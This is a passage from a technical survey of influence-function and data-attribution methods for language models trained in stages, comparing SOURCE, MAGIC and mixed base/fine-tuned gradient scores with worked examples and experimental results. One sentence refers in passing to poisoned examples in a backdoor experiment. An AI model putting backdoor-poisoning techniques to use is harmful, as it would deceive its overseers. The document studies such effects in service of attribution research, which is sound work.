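Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, call this the naive approach to pretraining data, before deriving a formula with a separate curvature for each stage. Compared with the two-stage result of SOURCE, it makes four substitutions:

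1. It uses the example's gradient at the end of fine-tuning in place of its average gradient during the stage that used it.
2. It uses one curvature matrix in place of two.
3. It leaves out the retention factor.
4. It uses one dataset size, or none, in place of two.

These substitutions may not all shift the result the same way. In an invented example with a single direction, pretraining has 1,000 documents, a curvature of 0.5 and a product of learning rate and steps of 100. Fine-tuning has 10 examples, a curvature of 3 and a product of 1. Every example has an average gradient of 1 during its own stage. Ignoring sign, the two-stage formula gives a pretraining document a score of about 0.0001 and a fine-tuning example 0.032, so one fine-tuning example counts for as much as 318 documents. The table shows how the substitutions change that number, separately and then together.

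| Substitution | Documents equal to one fine-tuning example |
|---|---|
| None | 318 |
| Final gradients, if a document's has fallen to a tenth | about 3,200 |
| Fine-tuning curvature for both stages | about 1,900 |
| No retention factor | 16 |
| One dataset size for both stages | 3 |
| All four | 10 |

In this example, the changes to gradients and curvature reduce the credit given to pretraining, while the changes to retention and dataset size increase it. Together they make a document look about 30 times as important as it was. Other numbers would give a different result. If the gradient of the fine-tuning example had shrunk, as happens when a model has learned its fine-tuning data well, using final gradients would favour pretraining. If pretraining had the higher curvature, fitting the curvature to the fine-tuning data would also favour pretraining.

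Leaving out the retention factor has a more predictable result within any single direction. In SOURCE this factor lies between zero and one, so omitting it always enlarges a document's effect in that direction. But a score adds up positive and negative effects over many directions, each with its own retention, so the omission can raise a particular web page's score, lower it or change its sign.

Dataset size can outweigh the other three. OLMo-2 has 1,800 pretraining documents for every later example, so a merged ranking that ignores dataset size can understate the fine-tuning examples by a factor of 1,800. The full correction applies only in steep directions. In flat directions, the rescaling is the learning rate times the number of steps. Dividing the number of steps by the dataset size gives the number of passes over the data divided by the batch size, so the correction there depends on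 how often the optimiser used an example and how large a step it took each time. Multiplying all fine-tuning scores by 1,800 would therefore not repair a single-checkpoint comparison.

### Tests on models trained in two stages

Bae and colleagues tested the two-stage version on image classifiers. In their first experiment, they trained a small three-layer network for 20 passes on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then for 10 passes on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the second, they trained ResNet-50, a much larger image network, for 30 passes on cartoons, photos and sketches, and then for 10 passes on art paintings. Each method scored examples from the earlier dataset against queries from the later one. To measure the true effects, the researchers drew 100 random subsets, each with half the data, and trained 20 models on each subset.

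Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with TracIn, TRAK, EK-FAC influence functions and a method that compares the model's internal representations of two images. TRAK and influence functions can't separate training stages, so the two datasets were merged for those two methods. SOURCE outperformed the other methods on the linear datamodeling score, and its scores from a single training run typically beat theirs averaged over ten runs. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numerical values.

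They also ran a more direct test on the rotated digits. For each of 100 digits that the model classified correctly, they removed the earlier-stage examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. Removing SOURCE's top-ranked examples caused more misclassifications than removing those of the other methods.

This is good evidence that SOURCE ranks first-stage data better than methods that ignore the order of training. It is weaker evidence about how to divide credit between stages, because nobody scored the second dataset in these experiments, and the linear datamodeling score can detect errors in how retention varies between directions but not an error that is the same in every direction.

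The setup was also very different from language model training. Both stages used the same task and loss, and if the five groups of digits were equally large, the second stage had about an eighth as many steps as the first, whereas Olmo 3's instruction fine-tuning had about a four-hundredth as many as its pretraining. ResNet-50 had also been trained on other images before the experiment began, and those images were not scored.

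Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) had already found signs that pretraining influence fades, in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*. They pretrained a small network to tell birds from frogs in CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on the other eight classes. When they tripled both the number of fine-tuning examples and the number of steps, the average absolute influence of a pretraining image fell from 0.22 to 0.15, which is the direction the retention factor predicts. However, these scores were computed, not measured by retraining, and the formula treats fine-tuning as a search for a minimum near the pretrained parameters. A better-trained model may also have smaller gradients on its test images, which would lower the influence of every example, including the fine-tuning ones. The experiment can't separate this effect from fading.

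### What SOURCE needs and assumes

SOURCE needs checkpoints from each stage it scores, along with the learning rates, step counts and the optimiser's rescaling. It computes gradients and curvature at every checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions. A faster variant averages the parameters within each segment and computes them only once per segment, using the averaged parameters. On FashionMNIST, this variant had a linear datamodeling score of 0.42, compared with 0.46 for the full method.

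The assumption of fixed averages is least plausible in pretraining, where it matters most for this problem. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that a large language model's curvature and gradients may change drastically during this stage. Using more segments would help but take more compute. The independence assumption is also rough, since the parameters barely move between steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution? (2026)* examined a broader group of methods that follow the training run and identified two factors that govern the error of the underlying approximation: the learning rate and the length of the run, which is very long in pretraining.

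Errors in the curvature also have a large effect on estimated retention, because retention falls exponentially as curvature rises. If the true product of learning rate, steps and curvature is 3, fine-tuning retains 5 per cent of a change in a given direction. A curvature estimate twice the true value gives 0.25 per cent, which understates the document's effect in that direction twentyfold. EK-FAC is approximate, and for Adam-type optimisers SOURCE uses an even simpler approximation inside the exponential.

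Within a single stage, SOURCE doesn't reliably outperform EK-FAC either. Quirke and colleagues measured a clear lead for SOURCE on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. But EleutherAI's *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*, a public replication of Bae and colleagues' own recipe, reports 0.476 for SOURCE and 0.468 for EK-FAC, each with a margin of 0.015, so using six checkpoints made almost no difference there. The case for SOURCE on a two-stage model therefore rests mainly on how it handles the boundary between stages, and less on better scores within each stage.

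### Exact differentiation with MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by computing the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of every training example. The method starts with the query gradient at the end of training and works backwards. At each step it restores the training state and the batch, records how the weights of that batch's examples affected the output, and passes the gradient back to the previous step. Storing every state would take too much space, so the method saves a few and recomputes the rest.

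Following training through both stages also answers an objection from those who defend scoring at the final checkpoint, which is that retraining produces other models. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. With these fixed, there is an exact answer to how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions with an adapter, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms, which a comparison between stages would require.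 The predictions got worse as they removed more data, because a derivative describes only small changes.

Each query takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model, which is practical for a question about a short fine-tuning run but hardly for one about pretraining. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights must not change the derivative abruptly, and many standard procedures aren't. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but this leaves the data from those steps unscored. The Gemma experiment likewise leaves all the pretraining data unscored, because it treats the pretrained model as the starting point.

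### What the tools can do now

Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, contains the first open implementations of both SOURCE and MAGIC, as well as a version of MAGIC that uses more disk space to reduce recomputation. In their largest demonstration, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with an adapter on 130 million tokens, mostly biology text, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 per cent. The fine-tuning run took about 1,000 steps at their batch size, while Olmo 3's pretraining took about 1.4 million.

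More compute alone may not close that gap. The full-run overflow in *MathaMAGICal* came from a gradient that grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step as MAGIC passed it backwards. Over 30,518 steps, that growth compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and the overflow left 44.7 per cent of the scores unusable. Even scores from a 400-step window at this model size failed to predict the results of retraining, though that window also used smaller batches than the windows that worked.

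This growth conflicts with the picture of fading influence. In SOURCE, an early change can only shrink, because the method's approximation of the curvature has no negative values. In the actual run, tiny early changes grew enormously. Both can be true if a small change affects an individual run unpredictably while its average effect over many runs, which SOURCE estimates, still fades. But then the retention factor doesn't describe what happened to one page's contribution in one particular model. Whether the average effect fades in large language models at the rate SOURCE predicts also remains to be shown.

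*MathaMAGICal* also includes models trained in two phases, where scoring only the later phase misses a large effect of the earlier one. One 86-million-parameter model was pretrained on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either case. Both were then trained for 800 steps on the same mixture of arithmetic problems. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. MAGIC's scores predicted the effects of removing data from the arithmetic phase almost perfectly, with linear datamodeling scores above 0.99. But MAGIC scored only the arithmetic data, so it assigned no credit to the code that had made one model learn much faster.

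## The case for combining base-model and fine-tuned gradients

Differentiating through more than a million pretraining steps isn't practical for a large model, so researchers who want to trace an assistant's answers to web documents compromise by using only two checkpoints. They compute the document gradients and the curvature on the base model, and the query gradient on the fine-tuned model.

### A two-stage formula with one factor missing

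Let $\theta_B$ be the base model's parameters, $\theta_F$ the fine-tuned model's, and $H_B$ the curvature of the pretraining loss at the base model. The mixed score is

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta_F)^\top (H_B + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_B).$$

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters, so every parameter in one model has a counterpart in the other, and the two models' gradients can meaningfully be multiplied. SOURCE's two-stage formula also multiplies gradients from the two models, and the mixed score differs from it mainly in leaving out the retention factor.

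Combining base-model and fine-tuned gradients comes closer to the two-stage formula than scoring at a single checkpoint does. The curvature comes from pretraining, the stage that used the document. The document's gradient comes from the end of pretraining, which is better than taking it after fine-tuning, though it is still not an average over pretraining. Dataset size no longer matters, because it is the same for every pretraining document.

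### Worked answers from Command R

Ruis and colleagues, who asked the Everest question, applied this design to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether the models solve maths problems by retrieving answers from pretraining data or by applying a learned procedure. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

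They used the fine-tuned models to produce the answers because these follow instructions much better. A base model asked to think step by step might not produce a worked solution, which would leave nothing to attribute. They left out the fine-tuning data because fine-tuning aims to make models follow instructions, and earlier research found that it mainly enhances abilities a model already has.

Ranking all the pretraining data for even one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they drew six examples from every pretraining batch, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. They estimated the curvature from a separate sample of 100,000 documents. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 highest-ranked documents contained the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the maths problems. For the larger model, the figures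 were 30 per cent and zero. Documents that helped with one slope problem tended to help with the others, and many of the highest-ranked ones explained how to calculate a slope in code or formulas.

A fine-tuned model writes all its answers in a similar style, so the query gradients in the mixed design might match documents by style. Ruis and colleagues partly checked for this by adding control questions that looked like the maths problems but needed no calculation, such as one that states the slope of a line and then asks for it. The scores for these questions mostly didn't correlate. The correlation between real maths problems seemed to come mostly from the procedure and partly from the formatting of the steps.

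### A map of Olmo 3's pretraining data

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used the same split on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, citing Ruis and colleagues. They considered single-document scores too noisy to interpret, so they sorted 5.68 million documents into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged the scores within each bin.

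Their queries came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests science reasoning. The other two are the social science and STEM parts of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They averaged the query gradients over each benchmark's questions. They also compressed every gradient and scaled it to unit length, so the scores compare only directions.

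SocialIQA's scores across the 576 bins had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other benchmark, while the other three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The bin with the strongest positive influence on SocialIQA combined literature with customer support and consisted largely of short book-club questions and answers. It had a negative influence on the other three benchmarks.

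Matlin and colleagues give two reasons for using the Instruct model together with the base model's curvature. First, the Instruct model follows the benchmark prompts more reliably. Second, using only the base model's curvature ties the scores to pretraining and avoids adding a fine-tuning term they had not measured. The second reason fits their method only loosely, because they combined the curvature estimate from 100,000 pretraining documents with one from the benchmark questions.

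They also computed a variant with query gradients from the base model, as a calibration check, but report no results from it. The comparison would have been useful because the base model was a realistic alternative, answering 80 per cent of the SocialIQA questions and 83 per cent of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly. It would have shown whether the choice of query model changes the map much for benchmarks like these. If it does, one would want to know which map better predicts the effect of removing data.

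The split also saves compute, because researchers can reuse a base model's document gradients for every assistant fine-tuned from it. If they took document gradients at a fine-tuned checkpoint, they would have to recompute them for each assistant. The document gradients took about 20,000 GPU-hours to compute, and the query gradients about 20.

### Treating fine-tuning as the identity

Both papers leave out this factor by explicitly assuming that the second-order term for fine-tuning is the identity, the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. In SOURCE, the matrix $e^{-\eta_2 K_2 H_2}$ carries a pretraining change through fine-tuning. Replacing it with the identity sets the retention factor to one in every direction, as if fine-tuning added its own changes and left all earlier ones intact.

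The assumption could also mean that the fine-tuning curvature $H_2$ is the identity. Retention would then be $e^{-\eta_2 K_2}$ in every direction, which would shrink every document's score by the same factor. The ranking would be the same under either reading. Both readings exclude the possibility that fine-tuning might preserve some changes better than others.

Assuming that a change from pretraining fully survives fine-tuning is reasonable when fine-tuning is short or its loss is nearly flat in the directions that matter for the query. If 90 per cent of the change survives, this assumption overstates the document's effect by only about 11 per cent. In steep directions, almost none of the change survives, so the score greatly overstates the document's effect.

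The harm from this assumption therefore depends on the query. An error in retention affects the score only in directions where both the document's push and the query gradient are large. The mixed score should be fairly accurate for finding the pages that taught the model the height of Everest, but much less accurate for finding why the assistant answers in full sentences or refuses a request.

HYDRA, which assumes full retention over the whole run, did worse than ordinary influence functions. The mixed design assumes full retention only for training after the base model, so its error should be smaller. For Olmo 3, however, the assumption must also hold through preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which use different losses from instruction fine-tuning.

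### Ranking documents without dividing credit

The mixed design can rank pretraining documents correctly without accounting for retention if retention is about the same in all the directions that matter for a query, but the order can be wrong if retention varies. Suppose one page pushes the Everest answer up by 1 unit through a fact that fine-tuning preserves at 90 per cent, and another pushes it up by 3 units through a habit of phrasing that fine-tuning preserves at 5 per cent. The mixed design scores the second page three times as high as the first. After fine-tuning, the first page's effect is 0.9 and the second's is 0.15, so the first page matters six times as much.

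The design can't divide credit between pretraining and fine-tuning, because neither team scored any fine-tuning examples. Extending it to both datasets wouldn't be enough, because it would still leave out the retention factor. In the earlier invented example, that omission alone cut the credit for one fine-tuning example from the equivalent of 318 pretraining documents to 16.

This matters for Ruis and colleagues' finding that individual documents usually had less influence on maths problems than on factual questions. They measured influence as the change in an answer's log-probability, divided by the answer's information content, and concluded that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason. Because this conclusion compares the size of scores across queries, it depends on retention being similar for both kinds. If the fine-tuning data contained many worked maths solutions,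 fine-tuning may have overwritten more of what pretraining contributed to such answers. The true influence of pretraining documents on the maths problems would then be even lower than measured, and some of the remaining credit would belong to fine-tuning examples that nobody scored. The finding that the same documents help with many slope problems is safer, because it compares patterns of scores and ignores their overall size.

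Matlin and colleagues used unit-length gradients, which rule out such comparisons of size. They also standardised the scores within each benchmark. Their map can show that one region of the web supports social reasoning more than another does, but not how much of the assistant's social reasoning came from the web.

### What the two teams tested

Both teams checked their scores by changing a model, but neither check covered the step from pretraining through fine-tuning.

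Ruis and colleagues removed examples from fine-tuning datasets and fine-tuned again, five times for each condition. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension test that often requires arithmetic. They removed 2,000 of the examples, chosen in three ways.

| How the removed examples were chosen | Accuracy after fine-tuning again |
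|---|---|
| At random | 57% |
| Highest gradient products | 43% |
| Highest EK-FAC influence | 38% |

EK-FAC also did better than gradient products on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Removing its top 300 examples raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 23.05, compared with 22.45 for gradient products and 22.15 for random removal. These results support using curvature and show that the scores can predict changes in accuracy as well as in log-probability. However, all these experiments used gradients from the fine-tuned checkpoint and scored fine-tuning data. Testing the mixed design would have required Ruis and colleagues to repeat some pretraining, which they describe as extremely expensive.

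Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to test pretraining documents without retraining. Unlearning trains a finished model further to make it worse at predicting chosen documents. Each update combined a step that raised the loss on the chosen documents with a step that lowered it on documents from other topics. They gave the two steps equal length so that neither dominated. They normally stopped training once the model predicted the chosen documents as badly as the original model predicted shuffled versions of them.

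For each of the 24 topics, Matlin and colleagues made the base model forget the 200 documents with the most influence on a benchmark and, in a separate run, 200 random documents from the same topic. With three random seeds, this gave 72 pairs of runs per benchmark. The table shows their reported median difference in accuracy lost.

| Benchmark | Extra loss from forgetting influential documents, in percentage points | 95% interval |
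|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly identified documents that matter for SocialIQA. The evidence for MMLU STEM is weak, and there is none for the other two benchmarks. ARC-Challenge is a poor test because accuracy on it barely fell no matter which documents were unlearned.

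Choosing whole topics by their scores worked less well. Industrial topics had the highest-scoring bin for both parts of MMLU, but unlearning industrial documents did little damage to either. Matlin and colleagues later tried unlearning on a set of questions about other people's thoughts and feelings. Unlearning documents about social life reduced accuracy by about 24 points more than a control did, though that topic had a middling influence score. Across all topics, the scores and the damage were almost uncorrelated.

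Even the SocialIQA result doesn't directly support the mixed design. The query gradients came from the Instruct model, but the accuracy losces were measured on the base model, with no fine-tuning between unlearning and measurement, so the test can't detect an error in the assumed retention. When the scores and accuracy losses disagree, it also isn't clear whether the scores are wrong or the two models respond differently. Unlearning also starts from a finished model, so it measures that model's sensitivity to further training more than what the documents originally contributed. A more direct test would unlearn the documents in the base model, repeat the instruction fine-tuning and measure the resulting assistant.

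### Base, fine-tuned, mixed or averaged

The mixed design is one of several ways to choose the gradients. Averaging is another, but it can mean three different things.

Two of these are the versions of SOURCE, which average within a stage. The full method averages gradients and curvature, and the faster variant averages parameters. The variant is slightly less accurate on FashionMNIST, which is unsurprising because the gradient at an average of several checkpoints isn't the average of their gradients. The drop in accuracy could be larger in pretraining, where the parameters move much further.

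Averaging across the boundary between stages is harder to justify. Suppose we average each example's gradients at the base and fine-tuned checkpoints. For a fine-tuning example, these checkpoints are the start and end of its own stage, so the average is a rough version of what SOURCE computes. For a pretraining example such as a web page, the gradient at the fine-tuned checkpoint comes from after the optimiser stopped using the page, which distorts the average. This can bias comparisons between pretraining and fine-tuning data even though the method treats every example alike. Averaging the curvature has a similar problem, because the result mixes two data distributions and doesn't describe either stage.

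| Choice | Question it answers | What to store | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All base | Which documents make the base model more likely to give this answer? | Base checkpoint | Misses everything fine-tuning changed |
| All fine-tuned | How would the assistant respond to further training on this example? | Fine-tuned checkpoint | Distorts contributions from pretraining, in either direction |
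| Mixed | Which documents would matter most if fine-tuning preserved every earlier change? | Both checkpoints | Overstates changes that fine-tuning erased |
| Gradients averaged within a stage | What did the example contribute on average during its stage? | Several checkpoints per stage | Hides changes within the stage |
| Parameters averaged within a stage | The same, with less compute | One averaged checkpoint per stage | Less accurate, especially if the parameters moved far |
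| Averaged across the boundary | No clear question about either stage | Both checkpoints | Blends two data distributions |

The two rows for averaging within a stage still need the retention factor to describe a pretraining document's effect on the fine-tuned model. With that factor, they become the two versions of SOURCE. All rows also require the training examples or gradients computed from them in advance. Storage is a small problem compared with compute if the gradients are compressed. Matlin and colleagues' compressed gradients took up only 44 gigabytes, at about 8 kilobytes per document.

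For a question about an assistant's knowledge, the mixed design seems the best option that needs no checkpoints from within a stage. It explains the answer the assistant actually gives, while using each document's gradient at the base model, where pretraining ended. If the base model gives the same answer in much the same words, using only the base model is a reasonable alternative. This avoids any assumption about retention, but it explains the base model's answer rather than the assistant's.

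That preference rests on the derivation, since there is no direct evidence for it. Neither Ruis and colleagues nor Matlin and colleagues report how different checkpoints would change their rankings. Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with other attribution methods in their two-stage experiments, but not with a mixed score. Their rotated-digits experiment would be a good place to start, because models retrained on subsets of the first-stage data are already available. One would only need to compute the scores in each of these ways and see which best predicted the retraining results.

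## Whether fine-tuning shifts gradients towards fine-tuning examples

The mixed design takes each document's gradient from the base model, while a single-checkpoint score takes it from the fine-tuned model, after thousands of training steps on other data. Those steps change the gradients of both pretraining documents and fine-tuning examples, in some ways that favour fine-tuning examples and others that count against them. A model with one parameter can show both effects.

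### A one-parameter example

In this invented example, the model has a single parameter $\theta$, and each training example has a target $t$ and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - t)^2$. The gradient is $\theta - t$, so a gradient descent step on an example moves $\theta$ towards the example's target, and the step is larger when $\theta$ is further away. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the undamped influence function and the plain gradient product give the same score. The output function is $\theta$ itself. We can read $\theta$ as the model's tendency to answer questions in full. At 0 the model continues a list of questions with more questions, and at 1 it answers like an assistant.

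The pretraining targets average 0, and pretraining has converged to $\theta = 0$. The fine-tuning targets average 1. Fine-tuning stops when the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 3. By then $\theta$ has covered all but $e^{-3}$, or about 5 per cent, of the distance from 0 to 1, so it is about 0.95.

A web page with a target of 0.5, such as a quiz with terse answers, had a gradient of −0.5 at the base model, so extra weight on the page would have raised the parameter. Fine-tuning preserves 5 per cent of that push, so the page's true effect on the output is +0.025. But fine-tuning also moves the parameter to 0.95, past the page's target, where the gradient is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and the page's score is −0.45. The quiz helped the model learn to answer, but its score has the wrong sign and a magnitude 18 times too large.

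The score for a fine-tuning example with a target of 1 is wrong in a different way. Let $s$ be the learning rate times the number of fine-tuning steps so far. By then the example's gradient has shrunk to $-e^{-s}$, and the remaining steps preserve $e^{-(3-s)}$ of the update's effect. The product of their sizes is $e^{-3}$ at every $s$, so the effects over the whole stage add up to $3e^{-3}$, or +0.149. At the final checkpoint the gradient is only −0.05, so the example scores +0.050, a third of its true effect.

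These values have not yet been divided by each stage's dataset size. Ranking from most positive to most negative puts the fine-tuning example first and the quiz far below it, as if the quiz had made the answer less likely. Ranking by absolute size makes the quiz look nine times as influential as the fine-tuning example, although the quiz's true effect was a sixth as large. Signed rankings therefore favour the fine-tuning example even though its score understates its effect.

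The errors also depend on how long fine-tuning lasts.

| Learning rate × steps | Quiz page, true effect | Quiz page, score | Fine-tuning example, true effect | Fine-tuning example, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.452 | +0.405 | +0.090 | +0.905 |
| 1 | +0.184 | −0.132 | +0.368 | +0.368 |
| 3 | +0.025 | −0.450 | +0.149 | +0.050 |
| 6 | +0.001 | −0.498 | +0.015 | +0.002 |

After very short fine-tuning, the quiz's score is nearly right, but the fine-tuning example's score is ten times too large because the formula assumes that the model has trained to the minimum. The quiz's score changes sign once the parameter passes 0.5. The fine-tuning example's score becomes too small once the product passes 1.

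Scoring at the fine-tuned checkpoint doesn't underrate every pretraining document. After the fine-tuning run that stops at 0.95, a page with a target of 1 would be scored correctly, and a page with a target of 2 would score +1.05 when its true effect was +0.10. SOURCE isn't exact either. With one segment for fine-tuning, it would give the fine-tuning example +0.30, twice the true effect, because it uses an average gradient and ignores that the largest pushes come early and have the most time to fade.

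### The shift that old documents share

Something similar happens in a model with billions of parameters, at least to a first approximation. Write $\theta_B$ and $\theta_F$ for the base and fine-tuned parameters again, and let $H_z$ be the curvature of the loss on one pretraining document $z$. Then

$$\nabla L(z,\theta_F) \approx \nabla L(z,\theta_B) + H_z(\theta_F - \theta_B).$$

The first term on the right is the gradient that the mixed design uses. The second exists only because fine-tuning moved the parameters, and a training step on it would pull them back towards the base model. If pretraining converged, the first term averages to zero over all the documents, while $H_z$ averages to the pretraining curvature. If the score also uses that curvature, the average document scores

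$$-\nabla f(\theta_F)^\top(\theta_F - \theta_B),$$

which is roughly minus the amount by which fine-tuning raised the output. In the one-parameter example this is −0.95. So if fine-tuning made a response more likely, the average web document gets a negative score for that response, whatever the document contains.

The size of this shift depends on the query. For the Everest answer, it probably comes mostly from the phrasing rather than the height, so it would be smaller for an output function that covers only the digits than for one that covers every token.

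Because all the documents share this shift to some degree, it partly cancels when they are ranked only against each other. An experiment by Bao and colleagues is consistent with this. They asked BLOOMZ-560m, a small fine-tuned language model, factual questions such as "Where was X born?" and compared how highly two methods ranked the sentences that state the fact. One method took everything from the fine-tuned model, while the other, their two-stage formula, took document gradients from the base model.

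The two-stage method found the right sentences more often when damping was light, but with damping of $10^{-4}$ the gap was small. Heavy damping removes most of the effect of curvature, so the methods then differ mainly in where they took the document gradients. That difference seems to have mattered little for ranking these sentences. However, a sentence that states a fact didn't necessarily influence the model. The experiment also scored no fine-tuning examples, so it can't show how the shift affects a merged ranking.

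### How much instruction tuning forgets

The one-parameter model loses 95 per cent of what it had learned, far more than most real fine-tuning seems to erase. Bao and colleagues compared two base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the weights had changed by at most 8 per cent of their original norm. This alone doesn't show that the gradients stayed the same, since even a small change in the weights along a steep direction can change a document's gradient considerably.

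Tests of what models still know are more informative. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, 2025) compared models before and after almost 30 training procedures, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training and wrongly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Average accuracy would have hidden losses that were offset by newly learned answers.

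Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models forgot less. Many answers to maths questions changed from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues caution that a wrong answer may mean only that the prompt no longer brings out knowledge the model still has. The model can also keep choosing the right option but with much less confidence, which a count of right answers would miss. Still, these results suggest that instruction tuning doesn't reverse the gradients of most factual documents as completely as it did for the quiz.

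Forgetting also seems to concentrate in questions whose gradients conflict most with the new training. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) divided questions with conflicting gradients into thirds by the strength of the conflict. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters forgot 48.9 per cent of the MMLU questions in the third with the strongest conflict and 1.4 per cent in the third with the weakest. On a commonsense benchmark, the figures were 38.1 and 3.7 per cent.

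If the same holds for pretraining documents, the shift will be uneven. Documents that conflict with the fine-tuning data should acquire large gradients that point away from the assistant's behaviour, while the gradients of other documents should change little. The conflicting documents' negative scores would accurately measure sensitivity, since more training on them would push the model away from that behaviour. But the scores wouldn't show that these documents had worked against the assistant's answer all along. Some of them, like the quiz, may have prepared the base model to learn that answer.

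### Small gradients from well-fitted examples

Gradients grow for old documents the model has forgotten and shrink for recent ones it has learned well. Once a model predicts every token of a fine-tuning answer with near certainty, the answer's gradient and score are both close to zero, however much the model learned from the example. This probably happened to the poisoned examples in the backdoor experiment.

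The size of this effect depends on the number of passes over the data. Olmo 3's instruction fine-tuning used only two passes over about two million examples, so it probably left many of them poorly fitted. A run that repeats a few thousand examples many times can memorise them. Two models might then have learned equally much from their fine-tuning examples, even though the examples' scores are many times smaller for one model than for the other. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether fine-tuning has converged, and therefore at which parameters to compute influence. Some researchers try to correct for such fitting errors by subtracting the influence computed on the base model.

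Gradients vanish more for some fine-tuning examples than for others. An example with a wrong or unusual answer may keep a large gradient because the rest of the data contradicts it. The examples that rank highest at the final checkpoint may therefore be ones the model failed to learn, while those it learned thoroughly rank low. In the one-parameter model, a fine-tuning example with a target of 1.2 scores five times as high as one with a target of 1, though its true effect is a little more than twice as large.

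### Examples that share the query's format

Fine-tuning examples also share a format with most queries. Both contain a response in the assistant's style and usually a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. A web page has neither. If gradients strongly reflect format, an instruction example about cooking could align better with the Everest query than a web page about the Himalayas does.

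*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* tested how much format matters by varying it separately from content. It used five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school maths, science and predicting the output of code, and put each into seven answer formats: two yes-or-no formats, four multiple-choice formats with different labels, and JSON, a structured data format. Any two of the resulting 35 datasets could share their questions, their type of format, both or neither.

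For 64 examples from each dataset, the study computed the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens. It left out the embedding tables so that two answers wouldn't look similar just because they contained the same words. It then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets. Individual gradients are noisy, which pulls this average towards zero, so the study divided it by a measure of how similar the gradients are within each dataset. For example, if the average cosine is 0.04 within each of two datasets and 0.016 between them, the corrected similarity is 0.4.

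| What two datasets share | Corrected cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Type of answer format, with different questions | about 0.4 |
| Questions, with different types of answer format | about 0.0 |
| Neither | −0.001 on average |

The gradient of a maths problem with the answer "B" was much more similar to that of a trivia question with the answer "C" than to that of the same maths problem with the answer "True". The order of similarity was the same in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

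Format also affected which examples were chosen by LESS, a widely used data selection method. For each of three benchmarks, LESS picked the top 5 per cent of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples, which contained no data from the benchmarks. In its selections for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the pool. Step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in the selections for a set of reasoning tasks, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in those for a test with short answers.

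This alignment may be partly legitimate. Examples with letter answers can teach a model to answer with letters, and according to the study, matching the format often improves benchmark scores. If the query's output function covers the whole response, examples that taught the response's form deserve some credit. The error is to treat a high score as evidence that an example supplied the content.

The experiment compared only supervised examples, so applying its results to web pages is an extrapolation. Web pages also vary in format, and a page of questions and answers may resemble a chat more than an essay does. The loss on a web page usually covers every token, while the study computed gradients only on answers. The difference between a chat and an ordinary web page probably matters at least as much as the difference between "B" and "True", but the experiment didn't measure this.

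*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) offers weak evidence of the same effect. It fine-tuned a language model for tutoring in low-resource languages and computed gradient products between training and validation examples at the fine-tuned checkpoint. Most training examples had a positive average score across the validation set. Either a shared format or a shared task would produce this pattern.

Computing the document gradients at the base model wouldn't remove the effect of format. *Form Over Content* found the same order at the base, fine-tuned and Instruct stages of OLMo, and at pretraining checkpoints as early as 1 billion tokens. Unlike forgetting and vanishing gradients, this advantage for fine-tuning examples doesn't come from the choice of checkpoint. The mixed design would therefore also favor fine-tuning examples if someone extended it to both kinds of data.

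### What cosine normalisation repairs

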